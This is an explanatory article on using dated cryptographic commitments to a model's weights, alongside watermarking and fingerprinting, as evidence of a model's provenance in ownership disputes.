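# Timestamped commitments to model weights as evidence of where a model came from

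## What a developer may need to prove about a model

A timestamped commitment to model weights is a short value that an AI developer publishes, with a checkable date, to fix the exact contents of a trained model without revealing them. The developer computes it from the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, usually when training ends. If someone later steals the model, the developer can open the commitment by revealing the weights and a random value used along with them, and others can then check that they match the published value. Making a commitment doesn't change the model, whereas watermarking plants a recognisable mark in it and often depends on a secret key to find that mark again.

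The usefulness of such a record depends on what its owner wants to prove. "This model is ours" combines at least five claims, and a dated commitment supports some of them far better than others. Distinguishing them requires some background on how models are made, how people copy them, and what the cryptographic tools do.

### Weights, training and copying

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, the weights start out random, and the training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs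 hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters), at two bytes each, the file is about 140 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

Someone who has the file can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so the fine-tuned copy keeps most of what the expensive first stage of training produced.

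A developer can distill a model without having its weights file. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, so the student's developer only has to collect the teacher's answers. According to the same review, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one.

An invented case will help to keep these apart. A laboratory finishes training a 70-billion-parameter language model on 1 March and publishes a timestamped commitment to its weights on 2 March. It keeps the file private and sells access through an API, an interface through which customers' programs send questions and receive answers. In September a rival begins to offer a model that behaves suspiciously like the laboratory's. It could be:

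- (a) the identical file, which an employee carried out of the building;
- (b) a fine-tuned copy, which the rival made by taking that file and training it further, say on legal documents;
- (c) a distilled model, which the rival made by buying API access, collecting a large number of answers and training a network of its own on them.

A customer typing questions into the rival's service might have no way to tell which of the three is behind it.

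### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, as the US standards agency NIST states in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002). For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Similarly, changing the last digit of one weight in a 140-gigabyte file will almost certainly change the file's digest.

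Nobody should be able to cheat by finding a second file with the same digest. How hard this is depends on who is cheating. Someone who wants to pass off a different file as the laboratory's must match a digest that already exists. By the formula in NIST's reference page *Hash Functions*, that takes roughly 2^225 steps for a 140-gigabyte file hashed with SHA-256. A dishonest laboratory has an easier job, because it can prepare both files before it publishes anything, and any two files with the same digest will do. That takes about 2^128 steps. Both computations are far beyond any computer.

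A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce the signature, so if the laboratory signs the sentence "On 2 March we held a model with this digest", a reader can confirm that the holder of the laboratory's key signed exactly those words. Hashing lets the reader check that nobody has changed the message since, a use that Route Fifty's *Revised standards for hashing algorithms get final approval* (2008) describes for US government systems. However, the signature does not prove that the sentence is true, and the reader has only the signer's word for the date.

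Signatures can also become less secure over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said that the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected and urged a faster move to them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes that move as a switch to new algorithms for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. This suggests, but does not establish, that the weaknesses are in those algorithms and not in hashing. Still, a laboratory that signs a record now and may need it in ten years has a good reason to use a post-quantum signature.

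### Accuser, suspect and judge

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual names for the parties to a dispute. An accuser claims that a suspect's model is stolen and presents evidence to a judge, who decides. The judge could be a court, an arbitrator, or a hosting platform that has received a complaint. In the invented case, the laboratory is the accuser and the rival is the suspect.

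Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) note in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* that the burden of proof generally lies with the holder of the rights. A developer therefore has to think about evidence before it needs any. The judge cannot simply trust whoever presents evidence, because a rival who honestly trained its own model must be able to win. Liu and colleagues argue that protection against a malicious accuser matters just as much as protection against a malicious suspect, and that most existing methods prioritize protection against the suspect.

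Some disputes are about licence terms rather than theft. When a developer publishes its weights under a licence, anyone can lawfully have a copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's terms, which require products that use its models to acknowledge that they are "Built with Meta Llama 3". In such a case, the accuser needs to show only that the suspect's product runs on the licensed model.

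What the judge can find out depends on how much of the suspect's model they can inspect. A judge who has the weights can hash the file, compare it number by number with the accuser's, and run the model while recording the activity in its inner layers. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes one method that uses this activity, REEF, which feeds both models the same inputs and compares how their inner layers respond. Lederer and colleagues consider access to a suspect's parameters often unrealistic. A rival that runs its model on its own servers has no wish to hand it over, although a court might be able to order it to, or a hosting platform might already have the file.

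More often the judge can only send queries and read the answers. Liu and colleagues' procedure requires only this access, and the suspect need not know about the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes APIs that return the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) from those that return only the text. The probabilities are useful because they show how close the model came to answering differently.

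The judge may have even less to work with, only some text and no way to get more. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a social media account whose posts the accuser believes her own model generated. This is strictly harder than the query setting, since anyone who can query a model can also get text from it.

*Stemma* (2026), a method for testing whether two models are related, assumes that the examiner can read detailed internal scores from the accuser's model but can get only text from the suspect's. This is probably the usual situation. A commitment covers only the accuser's model. It establishes what the laboratory had in March, but the judge can't check the rival's file against it until he or she obtains that file.

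### Five claims and their evidence

"This model is ours" can mean any of the following:

1. Existence: these weights existed by a given date.
2. Possession: this party held them then.
3. Training: this party trained them.
4. Identity: the suspect's file is the same model.
5. Derivation: the suspect's model derives from it.

The easiest thing to prove is that a model existed by a certain date. The developer needs a commitment to the weights, a trustworthy date for that commitment, and a later opening that matches it. Liu and colleagues suggest using a timestamped public bulletin board to establish the date. If the opened weights match a value that was on the board on 2 March, they existed by then, regardless of who posted the value.

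Proving possession requires linking the weights to a name. A signature on a digest is weaker evidence of this link than it looks, because anybody can copy a digest from a website and sign it without ever having seen the file. Liu and colleagues put the accuser's identity inside the committed data, next to the model, which is better because whoever computed the commitment needed both the weights and the name. It still shows only that someone with the weights made a record in the laboratory's name. The employee with the memory stick also had the weights, and perhaps so did the cloud company whose machines ran the training, so either could have made a record in their own name.

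A developer may need to prove separately that it trained the model. The evidence has to come from the training run itself, in the form of a training transcript. This contains the random seed, the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A judge could rerun part of the training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. A thief who took only the final weights would have to fabricate the transcript.

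Proving identity requires evidence about the rival's model. If the judge has the rival's file, comparing its digest with the committed one takes minutes, and a match settles the question. A mismatch proves very little, because the rival may have saved the weights in another format, rounded them, or altered a single one. The rival can even reorder the units inside a layer and rearrange their connections to match, which changes the file but none of the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trick. If the judge can only query the model, the digest is no use, and the evidence has to be behavioural. *One Sequence Is Enough* mentions model equality testing, which sends the same requests to an API and to a reference model and compares the distributions of their responses. A close match supports the accuser, but less strongly than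 matching digests would.

Proving that one model derives from another requires a statistical argument. Watermarks and fingerprints are both meant to show derivation. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), a watermark requires changing the model, while a fingerprint is a feature the model already has. An independence test assumes that the two models are unrelated and calculates how likely they would be to look this similar by chance. If that probability is very low, the assumption is rejected. Zhu and colleagues used such a test on weights to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for traces of the order in which the accuser's model was trained on its data. They need only the accuser's own record of that order and either query access to the suspect model or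 text it produced.

A resemblance between two sets of weights does not show which came first, and both could be fine-tuned copies of a third model. But if a laboratory can show that its weights existed on 2 March, and its rival can show nothing earlier, it is harder to argue that the laboratory copied the rival.

Researchers do not always distinguish identity from derivation. *Stemma*, for example, counts two models as related if they are the same or if one descends from the other. That is good enough for deciding whether a service deserves a closer look. The difference matters in a dispute, because an exact match can support a claim of identity but not one of derivation.

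In case (a), a judge who has the rival's file can check it against the opened commitment, and it will match. This proves both existence and identity. The rival's one good remaining reply is that it trained the model and the laboratory stole it. Matching files cannot refute that, because they would match whichever party copied the other, so the argument moves to dates and training transcripts.

In case (b) the direct check fails because further training has changed the weights, which gives them a completely different digest. The commitment still prevents the laboratory from seeing the rival's model in September, building something similar, and presenting it as the original from March. Evidence that the two models are related has to come from an independence test or something like it.

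Case (c) is the hardest. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it was trained from its own random starting weights, so by their definition a test on the weights should find no link between the two. The laboratory would have to look for traces in the rival's outputs, or in its own records of who bought API access and what they asked. Even if it found evidence of distillation, it might prove only that the rival did something permissible. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies objected to unauthorised access and broken terms of use, but called distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

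## Watermarks that depend on a secret key

A digest cannot identify the fine-tuned copy in case (b), but a watermark is meant to survive further training. One early design hides a string of bits in the weights, and another trains the model to give particular wrong answers.

### Bits hidden in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method for marking weights. The mark is a string of, say, 256 bits. The secret key is a table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit.

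The owner first picks a layer of the network. In the image classifiers that Uchida and colleagues used, a layer contains many filters, which are small blocks of weights. The owner averages the filters to get a single list of numbers, w. A thief can shuffle the filters without changing the model's answers, but shuffling doesn't change their average.

To read bit number j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the matching number in row j of the key and adds up the results:

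b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

Suppose w had only three numbers, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the row of the key was 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.12 = 0.03, which is above zero, so the bit is 1. If the owner wanted a 0, a tiny change to the weights would push the total below zero.

The owner makes those changes during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, E_0, which measures the network's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues reduce E_0 + λE_R instead, where

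E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

and y_j is the total for bit j, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. E_R is large when the weights give the wrong bits. The number λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much this counts against the network's real task.

They wrote 256 bits into a list of 576 averaged weights, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The marked network got 7.97% of test pictures wrong and the unmarked one 8.04%. Their explanation is that a network has far more weights than it needs, so many different settings work about equally well, and the extra loss steers training towards one that carries the bits. When they instead edited the weights of a finished network, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit read correctly.

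A judge can read this mark only with access to the suspect's weights.

### Wrong answers on secret images

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a watermark that a judge can check by querying the model. The owner collects a trigger set of 100 abstract images unrelated to the model's task and assigns each a random class (one was labelled "automobile"). During training, the owner adds two trigger images to every batch of ordinary examples, so the network memorises their labels while learning its main task. To test a suspect model, the judge sends it the trigger images and counts how many of the secret labels it returns.

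On CIFAR-10, the marked network gave the secret label for all 100 images, and an unmarked one did so for 7. Luck would predict about 10. If a model with ten classes has no connection to the owner's, then whatever class it gives for an image, a randomly chosen label will agree one time in ten. It will agree on all n images with probability 10^−n. A judge should tolerate some misses, and the chance of at least m matches is

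P = Σ_{k=m}^{n} C(n,k) (0.1)^k (0.9)^(n−k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. This gives:

| Images in the trigger set | Chance that all match | Chance that at least 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−10 | 9 × 10^−9 |
| 20 | 10^−20 | 1.6 × 10^−16 |
| 100 | 10^−100 | 6 × 10^−78 |

With 100 images, even 40 matches would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10^15, so a badly degraded watermark can still be strong evidence.

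All of this assumes that the owner chose the labels at random before seeing the suspect's answers. Anyone can send 100 odd images to a rival's model, write down the replies, and then present them as a secret trigger set with a perfect score. Adi and colleagues prevent this with commitments. The owner commits separately to every image and every label, and publishes the commitments before any dispute, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. The judge checks the openings first and queries the suspect afterwards. A thief who reads the board learns nothing about which images to look for. (An accuser can still cheat by preparing, in advance, images that many unrelated models get wrong in the same way.)

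So one of the founding designs in watermarking already needed a dated commitment. It committed to the key, though, and not to the model.

### Proving ownership can expose the key

To win a dispute, the owner has to show a judge the trigger set. Adi and colleagues point out that an adversary who learns it can retrain the model on those images to remove the watermark. They add that, for the same reason, a key in Uchida's design can be used for only one proof. The suspect can learn the trigger set even if the judge keeps it secret, because the images reach the suspect's own servers as queries.

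Adi and colleagues' best reply is that erasing the mark hardly matters once a trustworthy judge has recorded the test. But it could matter in a second dispute, against someone who has seen the evidence from the first. An owner can train several trigger sets into the model and use one per dispute, but a model can hold only so many before its accuracy suffers. Adi and colleagues also sketched a zero-knowledge check that would never reveal the trigger images, but left a practical version as an open problem.

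Opening a commitment to the weights is worse in one way, because it reveals the whole model to whoever checks it. But it doesn't damage the evidence, because a thief who sees the weights still can't change the commitment the laboratory published in March.

### Two marks in one model

If a rival can show its own watermark in the same model, it may not need to remove the owner's, because the judge would have two claims and no obvious way to choose between them.

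Forging a key for Uchida's design takes almost no effort. The rival can leave the model unchanged because it chooses its own key. It picks any 256 bits and draws a random row of numbers for each one. If a row gives the wrong bit, reversing the sign of every number in the row gives the right one. The 256 rows then form a key that extracts the rival's chosen bits from a model it never marked. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) forged keys by a more laborious method, training the key while holding the weights fixed. Their forgeries matched on 100% of the bits.

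NeuralMark requires the owner's bits to be the hash of the owner's key, so a forger who adjusts the key to correct one bit scrambles all the others. The bits also determine which weights carry the mark. The owner repeats the bit string along the weights of a layer and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds of this, roughly a sixteenth of the weights are left, and the owner writes the mark into averages of those. A rival with a different key will mostly select different weights.

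The judge accepts a claim if the key hashes to the claimed bits and at least 88.29% of those bits, or 227 out of 256, match those extracted from the weights. Yao and colleagues calculate that a forged key would pass with a probability below 2^−128. In their experiments, forged marks matched about 49% of the bits, as expected by chance. The calculation is a better reason to trust the design than these experiments, which tried only ten random forgeries because, they argue, the hash makes more sophisticated attacks infeasible.

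Hashing doesn't stop a rival from training a real second mark into a stolen model. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) did this to models marked with Adi and colleagues' method. They gave the attacker 5,000 of the original training images and at most ten passes over the data. On four tasks, the models then recognised between 93% and 98% of the attacker's trigger set and lost at most three percentage points of ordinary accuracy. On two of the tasks, recognition of the owner's original triggers fell to about half.

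In experiments by Adi and colleagues, a few rounds of fine-tuning wore away an attacker's added mark but left the owner's original in place, so a judge could tell which came first. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings and got the opposite result. On three of the tasks, the attacker's mark was still at 82% on average after fine-tuning, while the owner's had dropped to 57%. Because these results conflict, a judge shouldn't assume that the stronger mark is older.

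There are better ways to break the tie. Li and colleagues derive the mark from the owner's digital signature and train it in from the start, so that the model's ordinary accuracy depends on it. Adding a second mark then ruins the model, and repairing the damage took about ten times as much computation as training a new one from scratch. More simply, Yao and colleagues suggest that the owner produce a copy containing only the owner's mark. The rival can't do the same, because it has only ever had a model that already contained the owner's mark. This seems right for an ordinary theft, and a dated commitment to the owner's copy would make it more convincing, because the judge could see that the owner had not made it for the dispute. Dates can also settle ownership directly. DAWN, a scheme for marking models that people copy through an API, awards ownership to whoever registered their mark first.

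### Adding a name and a date

*PK-PoMLO* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas. The owner signs a message with a private key, shortens the signature to 128 bits, and fine-tunes the model until it carries those bits. The owner also records the signature and the matching public key on a blockchain, a public ledger with dated entries. A judge can then check when the claim appeared and whose key signed it. If that isn't enough, the judge can have the bits extracted from the model and check whether they match the shortened signature.

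This improves on a random secret string, which could belong to anybody. But Park and colleagues tested the design on only one small network, which recognises handwritten digits, and their prototype took its 128 bits from the owner's public key instead of the signature. Anyone can compute those bits, so the experiment doesn't test whether only the owner could have made the mark. The signatures also use an older elliptic-curve scheme that isn't post-quantum.

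The threshold also needs care. Park and colleagues consider accepting a match with up to 20% of the bits wrong, and they rightly say that a stranger's key would almost never pass, since the chance is about one in a trillion by the binomial formula. But a cheat who has learned the hidden bits can generate key pairs until one fits, and a trillion attempts is not many for a computer. Allowing only 10% of the bits to be wrong lowers the chance to about 10^−22. The blockchain date also gives some protection, since a key that the cheat finds after the theft will have a later date.

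The scheme can't stop a thief from following the same procedure. The owner adds the mark by fine-tuning a finished model, so a thief can do the same to the stolen model, using their own valid signature. The judge must then compare dates again.

### Removing the mark

Ordinary further training does little damage to the marks in either early design. Uchida and colleagues recovered all 256 bits after fine-tuning, and again after setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. MPAI, a standards body, re-tested both designs for its 2026 specification *Neural Network Watermarking*, and both marks were intact after ten more passes over the training data. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes a newer design that a judge can check with queries. Fine-tuning the stolen model, deleting weights and rounding weights also failed to remove its mark, as long as the model stayed usable.

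One of the more effective ways for a thief to destroy the mark is to write a new one over it. When Yao and colleagues did this to a model with Uchida's mark, giving the new mark a thousand times the usual weight in training, only 53.9% of the original bits still read correctly, which is hardly better than chance. The model was still 92.89% accurate. NeuralMark kept all of its bits under the same attack. Yao and colleagues destroyed the NeuralMark watermark by training much more aggressively, but the model's accuracy fell from about 94% to 75%, which would leave it of little use to a thief.

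*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying recent result for marks that rely on trigger inputs. Many such marks use ordinary images with a hidden pattern added and a new label attached, so the model's answer has to change somewhere between the plain image and the altered one. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern heavily distorts some ordinary images, gives them random labels, resets the network's last layer, and fine-tunes the network on a mixture of these and normal examples. This scrambles the model's answers in the region where the triggers are likely to be.

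The attack cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. Eight earlier removal methods had each failed on some of these watermarks. The attack needed only 5% of the CIFAR-10 examples, and accuracy stayed within 1.15% of the original. Xiao and colleagues didn't test it on Adi and colleagues' abstract images, which are not altered versions of other images, so it may work less well on them.

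They propose a similar watermark in response. They gather many unrelated images from outside the model's task and teach the model that these form an extra class. The attacker has no plain version of a trigger to start from. At least 70.15% of the triggers still worked on a copy of the model made through queries, even after the removal attack was run on that copy. This is encouraging, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and other people's attacks may do better.

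### What marking costs

Marking a model changes it slightly, but often too little to matter. Adi and colleagues' marked network was 93.81% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 93.42% for the unmarked one, a difference that is probably noise. Yao and colleagues found changes of around one percentage point or less in most of their tests, including some on two small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

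Other marks reduce accuracy or slow training more. Of the four that Xiao and colleagues attacked, one reduced accuracy by 1.5% and two reduced it by more than 10%. MPAI found that writing bits into the weights made training about 17% slower, and that a trigger set made it 63% slower. Such slowdowns would matter little for a small image classifier, but even a fraction of them would be hard to justify on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. MPAI did not test large language models, though, so these percentages may not carry over to them.

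The owner also has to plan ahead. Adi and colleagues could add a trigger set to a finished model, but fine-tuning removed it more easily than one trained in from the beginning. They also describe a trigger set as a backdoor, a deliberate fault that shows up only on inputs the owner knows, and a laboratory might not want to explain that to its customers. A commitment to the weights has none of these drawbacks, and the laboratory can make one on the day training ends without planning for it.

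### What a commitment cannot do

Adi and colleagues rejected hashing the weights because a little fine-tuning changes the hash. Their trigger set, a group of images with secret labels, survived further training much better. A marked network still gave every secret label after more training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. When they retrained their CIFAR-10 network for a different set of pictures, it still gave 72% of the secret labels.

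Adi and colleagues got that last figure by saving the network's original output layer and putting it back for the test. Without that step, the old labels usually can't appear, because retraining a model for a new task usually changes the list of answers it can give. A judge who can only send queries to a rival's service can't restore the original layer.

If the rival does not alter the answers, however, a judge can check a watermark without seeing the model file, which is not possible with a commitment to the weights. In case (b), the judge could send the laboratory's trigger inputs to the rival's service and count the matches, without a court order. As Lederer and colleagues note, the owner has to suspect a particular model before testing it, but that is true of both methods.

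A laboratory that is able to watermark its model could use both a watermark and a timestamped commitment. It would train the watermark into the model, then publish one dated record that commits to both the finished weights and the trigger set. Xiao and colleagues already assume part of this, since the owner in their scheme stores the trigger samples and the training data on a trusted platform with a timestamp.

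## Committing to a set of model weights

Such a record has to commit the laboratory to one set of weights without revealing them. Cryptographers call a tool that does this a commitment scheme, and they usually explain it with a locked box. The laboratory puts a message in the box, hands the box over and keeps the key. It can't change the message after that, and nobody can read it until the laboratory gives up the key.

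### Hiding and binding

Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, define a commitment scheme by two procedures. In the first, the sender uses a message m and fresh random bits to compute two strings, the commitment c and the opening d. The sender publishes c and keeps d. Later the sender reveals d, and anyone can run the second procedure on c and d, which returns either m or an error.

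Hiding means that c gives away almost nothing about m. Depending on the random bits, one message can lead to many different values of c, each with some probability. Halevi and Micali require that for any two messages, m₁ and m₂, these probabilities are nearly the same:

Σ_c |P(c | m₁) − P(c | m₂)| ≤ (a constant) × 2^−k

The security parameter k sets the strength of the scheme. At k = 128, 2^−k is about 3 × 10^−39, so even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than by guessing.

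Binding means that no feasible computation can produce one c with two openings that return different messages. This protects everyone else by preventing the laboratory from later changing the message it committed to, while hiding protects the laboratory by keeping c from revealing that message.

No commitment scheme can guarantee both that the message stays hidden and that the sender can't change it, if opponents have unlimited computing power. Such an opponent could try every message with every choice of random bits to see which messages produce the commitment c. If only one does, the opponent has found the hidden message. If two do, a sender with the same power could find both and open c as either one. At least one of the guarantees must therefore depend on some computation being too hard to carry out.

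### Building the commitment from a hash

The simplest way to commit to a set of weights is to publish only their digest. This is binding, but Halevi and Micali point out that anyone who receives a plain digest can test guesses against it. Nobody will guess 70 billion weights, but someone who already has a file can hash it and see whether it matches. If an employee offered the stolen model for sale, a buyer could use the laboratory's published digest to check that the model was genuine.

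The laboratory can prevent this by hashing a secret random value along with the weights. It draws a string r of 256 random bits and computes

C = SHA-256(r ‖ ID ‖ R)

where ‖ means joining strings end to end, ID is the developer's identity written out as text, and R is the root hash, a 32-byte digest that covers all the weights. The laboratory publishes C, which is also 32 bytes long. To open it, the laboratory reveals r, ID and the weights. The judge computes R from the weights, then C, and compares the result with the published value. Since r and R are always exactly 32 bytes long, there is only one way to cut the joined string back into its parts.

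Binding depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same digest. A laboratory that could open C to two different models would have found such a pair somewhere in the computation. If someone learns ten years from now to find such pairs for SHA-256, old commitments should still hold, because the laboratory would have to find an input that matches a value that was already public.

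Collision resistance doesn't guarantee hiding. Halevi and Micali warn that a collision-resistant hash function can still leak part of its input, even when the input includes random bits. For example, a function could output the last byte of its input followed by the input's SHA-256 digest. Finding a collision in this function is at least as hard as in SHA-256, yet anyone can read the last byte. So the formula for C also relies on the assumption, common among cryptographers, that SHA-256's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know r.

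Halevi and Micali's own scheme doesn't need it. The sender hashes the message to a short string s, then picks a random string x, about six times as long as s, and a random function h from a simple family, chosen so that h(x) = s. The commitment consists of the digest of x and a description of h. The digest is far too short to determine x, and h spreads the many possible values of x almost evenly over all the values s could have. With 256-bit digests, the commitment is roughly 290 bytes.

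The extra length has no downside, but the simpler formula is easier to explain to a judge, and a failure of hiding would do limited harm in this setting. A 32-byte value can't leak 140 gigabytes of weights, so at worst people could test files they already had. A failure of binding would be more serious because it would make the record worthless.

That is also the main argument against Pedersen commitments, a well-known alternative. They work in a group, a set of numbers with a suitable kind of multiplication, and use two fixed elements of it, g and h:

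C = g^m · h^r

For every possible message m there is exactly one r that gives this C, so C hides m perfectly. Binding depends on nobody knowing the number a for which h = g^a. Anyone who knew a could open C to any other message m′ by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/a. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a, and a laboratory with one could then open an old Pedersen commitment to any model it chose. The scheme helps with proofs about hidden numbers because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages. However, it is slow on long messages. Halevi and Micali's comparison implies around a trillion modular multiplications for a 140-gigabyte file, so a developer would apply the scheme to a digest.

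### The name inside the commitment

The hash includes the laboratory's name, ID, so that every copy of C opens to that name. Without ID, a rival could copy C from the bulletin board and post it under its own name. The rival couldn't open the copy at first, but it could once the laboratory had revealed r and the weights in a dispute. The two records would then differ only in their dates, and the rival's date might even be earlier if it had intercepted C on its way to the board.

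Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning*, consider a similar attack, in which a cheat replaces the signature on someone else's certificate with their own. In the paper's setting, several workers train a model jointly, and any of them may later need to prove their part in it. Xie and colleagues mark each worker's openings with that worker's secret key and leave the commitment itself unmarked. This also defeats copying, but each worker then has to protect a key, which isn't needed when the name is inside the hash.

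Companies change their names and two companies can share one, so a full legal name with a registration number is a safer choice for ID than a brand. The laboratory can also add the digest of its public signing key to ID, so it can later show that it controls the matching private key.

### A tree of hashes for 140 gigabytes

Computing R with a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets a judge check one piece of the model at a time. R could also be the SHA-256 digest of the whole file, but then the judge would need the whole file to check any part of it.

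For the 70-billion-parameter model, the laboratory cuts the 140 gigabytes of weights into blocks of 1 MiB, or 1,048,576 bytes. This gives 133,515 blocks, the last of them partly empty. The laboratory hashes each block, and these hashes are the leaves of the tree. It then joins the leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process on the results until a single hash remains, which is the root, R. Seventeen rounds of pairing could handle only 131,072 leaves, so the tree needs 18, with a fixed filler value in the unused places.

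Suppose the judge asks to see block 100,000. The laboratory hands over the block, r, ID and 18 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The judge hashes the block, joins the result to the first of the 18 and hashes the pair, joins that to the second, and so on up the tree. The last step gives R, from which the judge computes C. The 18 hashes take up 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. If the laboratory had hashed a plain list of all the block hashes, the judge would need the entire list, about 4.3 megabytes, for every check.

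Building the tree adds about 0.01% to the work of hashing the file. At one gigabyte a second, the two steps together take under two and a half minutes. Smaller blocks reveal less of the model at each check, since a 1 MiB block contains 524,288 weights and a 1 KiB block only 512. With 1 KiB blocks, the tree would have about 137 million leaves and 28 levels, but the 28 hashes needed to check a block would total only 896 bytes.

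Before hashing, the laboratory should put one byte in front of each block and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a block of weights. One of the 18 hashes is the plain hash of the neighbouring block, so a reader can use it to test a guess about that block. Such a guess could succeed if, for example, the laboratory built its model on public weights and left some layers unchanged. The laboratory can prevent these tests by mixing a separate secret value into each block's hash and revealing only the value for the block it opens.

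Tools of this kind already exist. The software library documented in docs.rs' *Crate hanfei_fa* arranges its tree by model, layer, parameter and chunk, so one hash can represent a whole layer.

A vector commitment fixes a list and lets the sender open a single entry. A Merkle tree does this with hashes, while Xie and colleagues' scheme uses algebra. In their scheme, the weights are values of a polynomial f, and the worker publishes C = g^f(A), where A is a secret point. The worker can update the proofs when one weight changes, without starting again, and can also merge several proofs into one. Both features are useful while a model is still in training.

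A laboratory that commits once to a finished model has little use for them, and the drawbacks are considerable. Computing C takes one exponentiation for each of the 70 billion weights, and each exponentiation is much slower than hashing a few bytes. Everyone also has to trust that nobody kept A, because anyone who knew it could find a different set of weights with the same f(A).

### The same weights in different bytes

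A hash depends on the exact bytes of its input, and the same model can be written as bytes in many ways. A model of this size consists of several hundred tensors (tables of numbers), and someone has to choose their order and format before hashing them.

The safetensors file format, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, specifies part of how weights are laid out in a file. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the numbers follow without gaps. The format also fixes the order of the bytes in each number and of the numbers in each tensor. But it allows spaces at the end of the header and a free-form metadata section for notes.

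The library's source code, in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, sorts the tensors by number format and then by name, but according to a comment in the code, earlier versions may have used other orders. The code also holds the metadata in an unordered table, so entries can come out in a different order each time someone saves the file. By 2025, a user had reported this in an issue titled "Metadata written in random order", listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Swapping two metadata entries in the header changes the digest of the whole file, even though every weight is the same.

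Splitting a file into blocks can make this worse. Eight extra bytes in the header shift every weight by eight bytes, which changes almost every leaf of the tree. The laboratory should therefore leave the header out of the blocks and start a new block at the beginning of each tensor. That adds at most one block per tensor, and the tree still has 18 levels.

Changing the number format has the same effect. Suppose one weight is 0.15625. In bfloat16, a two-byte format common in training, a computer stores it as 3E20 (in hexadecimal, a compact way to write bits). In float16, another two-byte format, it is 3100, and in float32, a four-byte format, it is 3E200000. If the rival saves the stolen model in float32, every weight keeps its exact value, but the file grows to 280 gigabytes and 267,029 blocks, and its root is completely different.

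A canonical format solves this problem by allowing only one way to write any given set of weights. The laboratory's rules might be: sort the tensors by name, write each one row by row in bfloat16, write a table that two layers share only once, and leave out all metadata. The judge then rewrites the rival's file by the same rules before hashing it. This undoes some changes but not others:

| What the rival did to the file | Digest of the file as found | Root after rewriting |
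|---|---|---|
| Edited the metadata | Different | Matches |
| Saved the tensors in another order | Different | Matches |
| Converted bfloat16 to float32 | Different | Matches |
| Converted bfloat16 to float16 | Different | Matches only if no weight lost digits |
| Rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits | Different | Different |
| Changed one weight | Different | Different |

Float16 represents very small numbers less precisely than bfloat16, so weights closer to zero than about 0.000008 may lose digits, and even one changed weight changes the root. Most of the individual blocks might still match, which matters for altered copies. Quantization, which rounds weights to 8 or 4 bits, turns many different weights into the same value, so no rule can recover the originals. But if the rival used a standard tool that always gives the same result, the judge can open the commitment, run the laboratory's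 weights through that tool, and compare the output with the rival's file.

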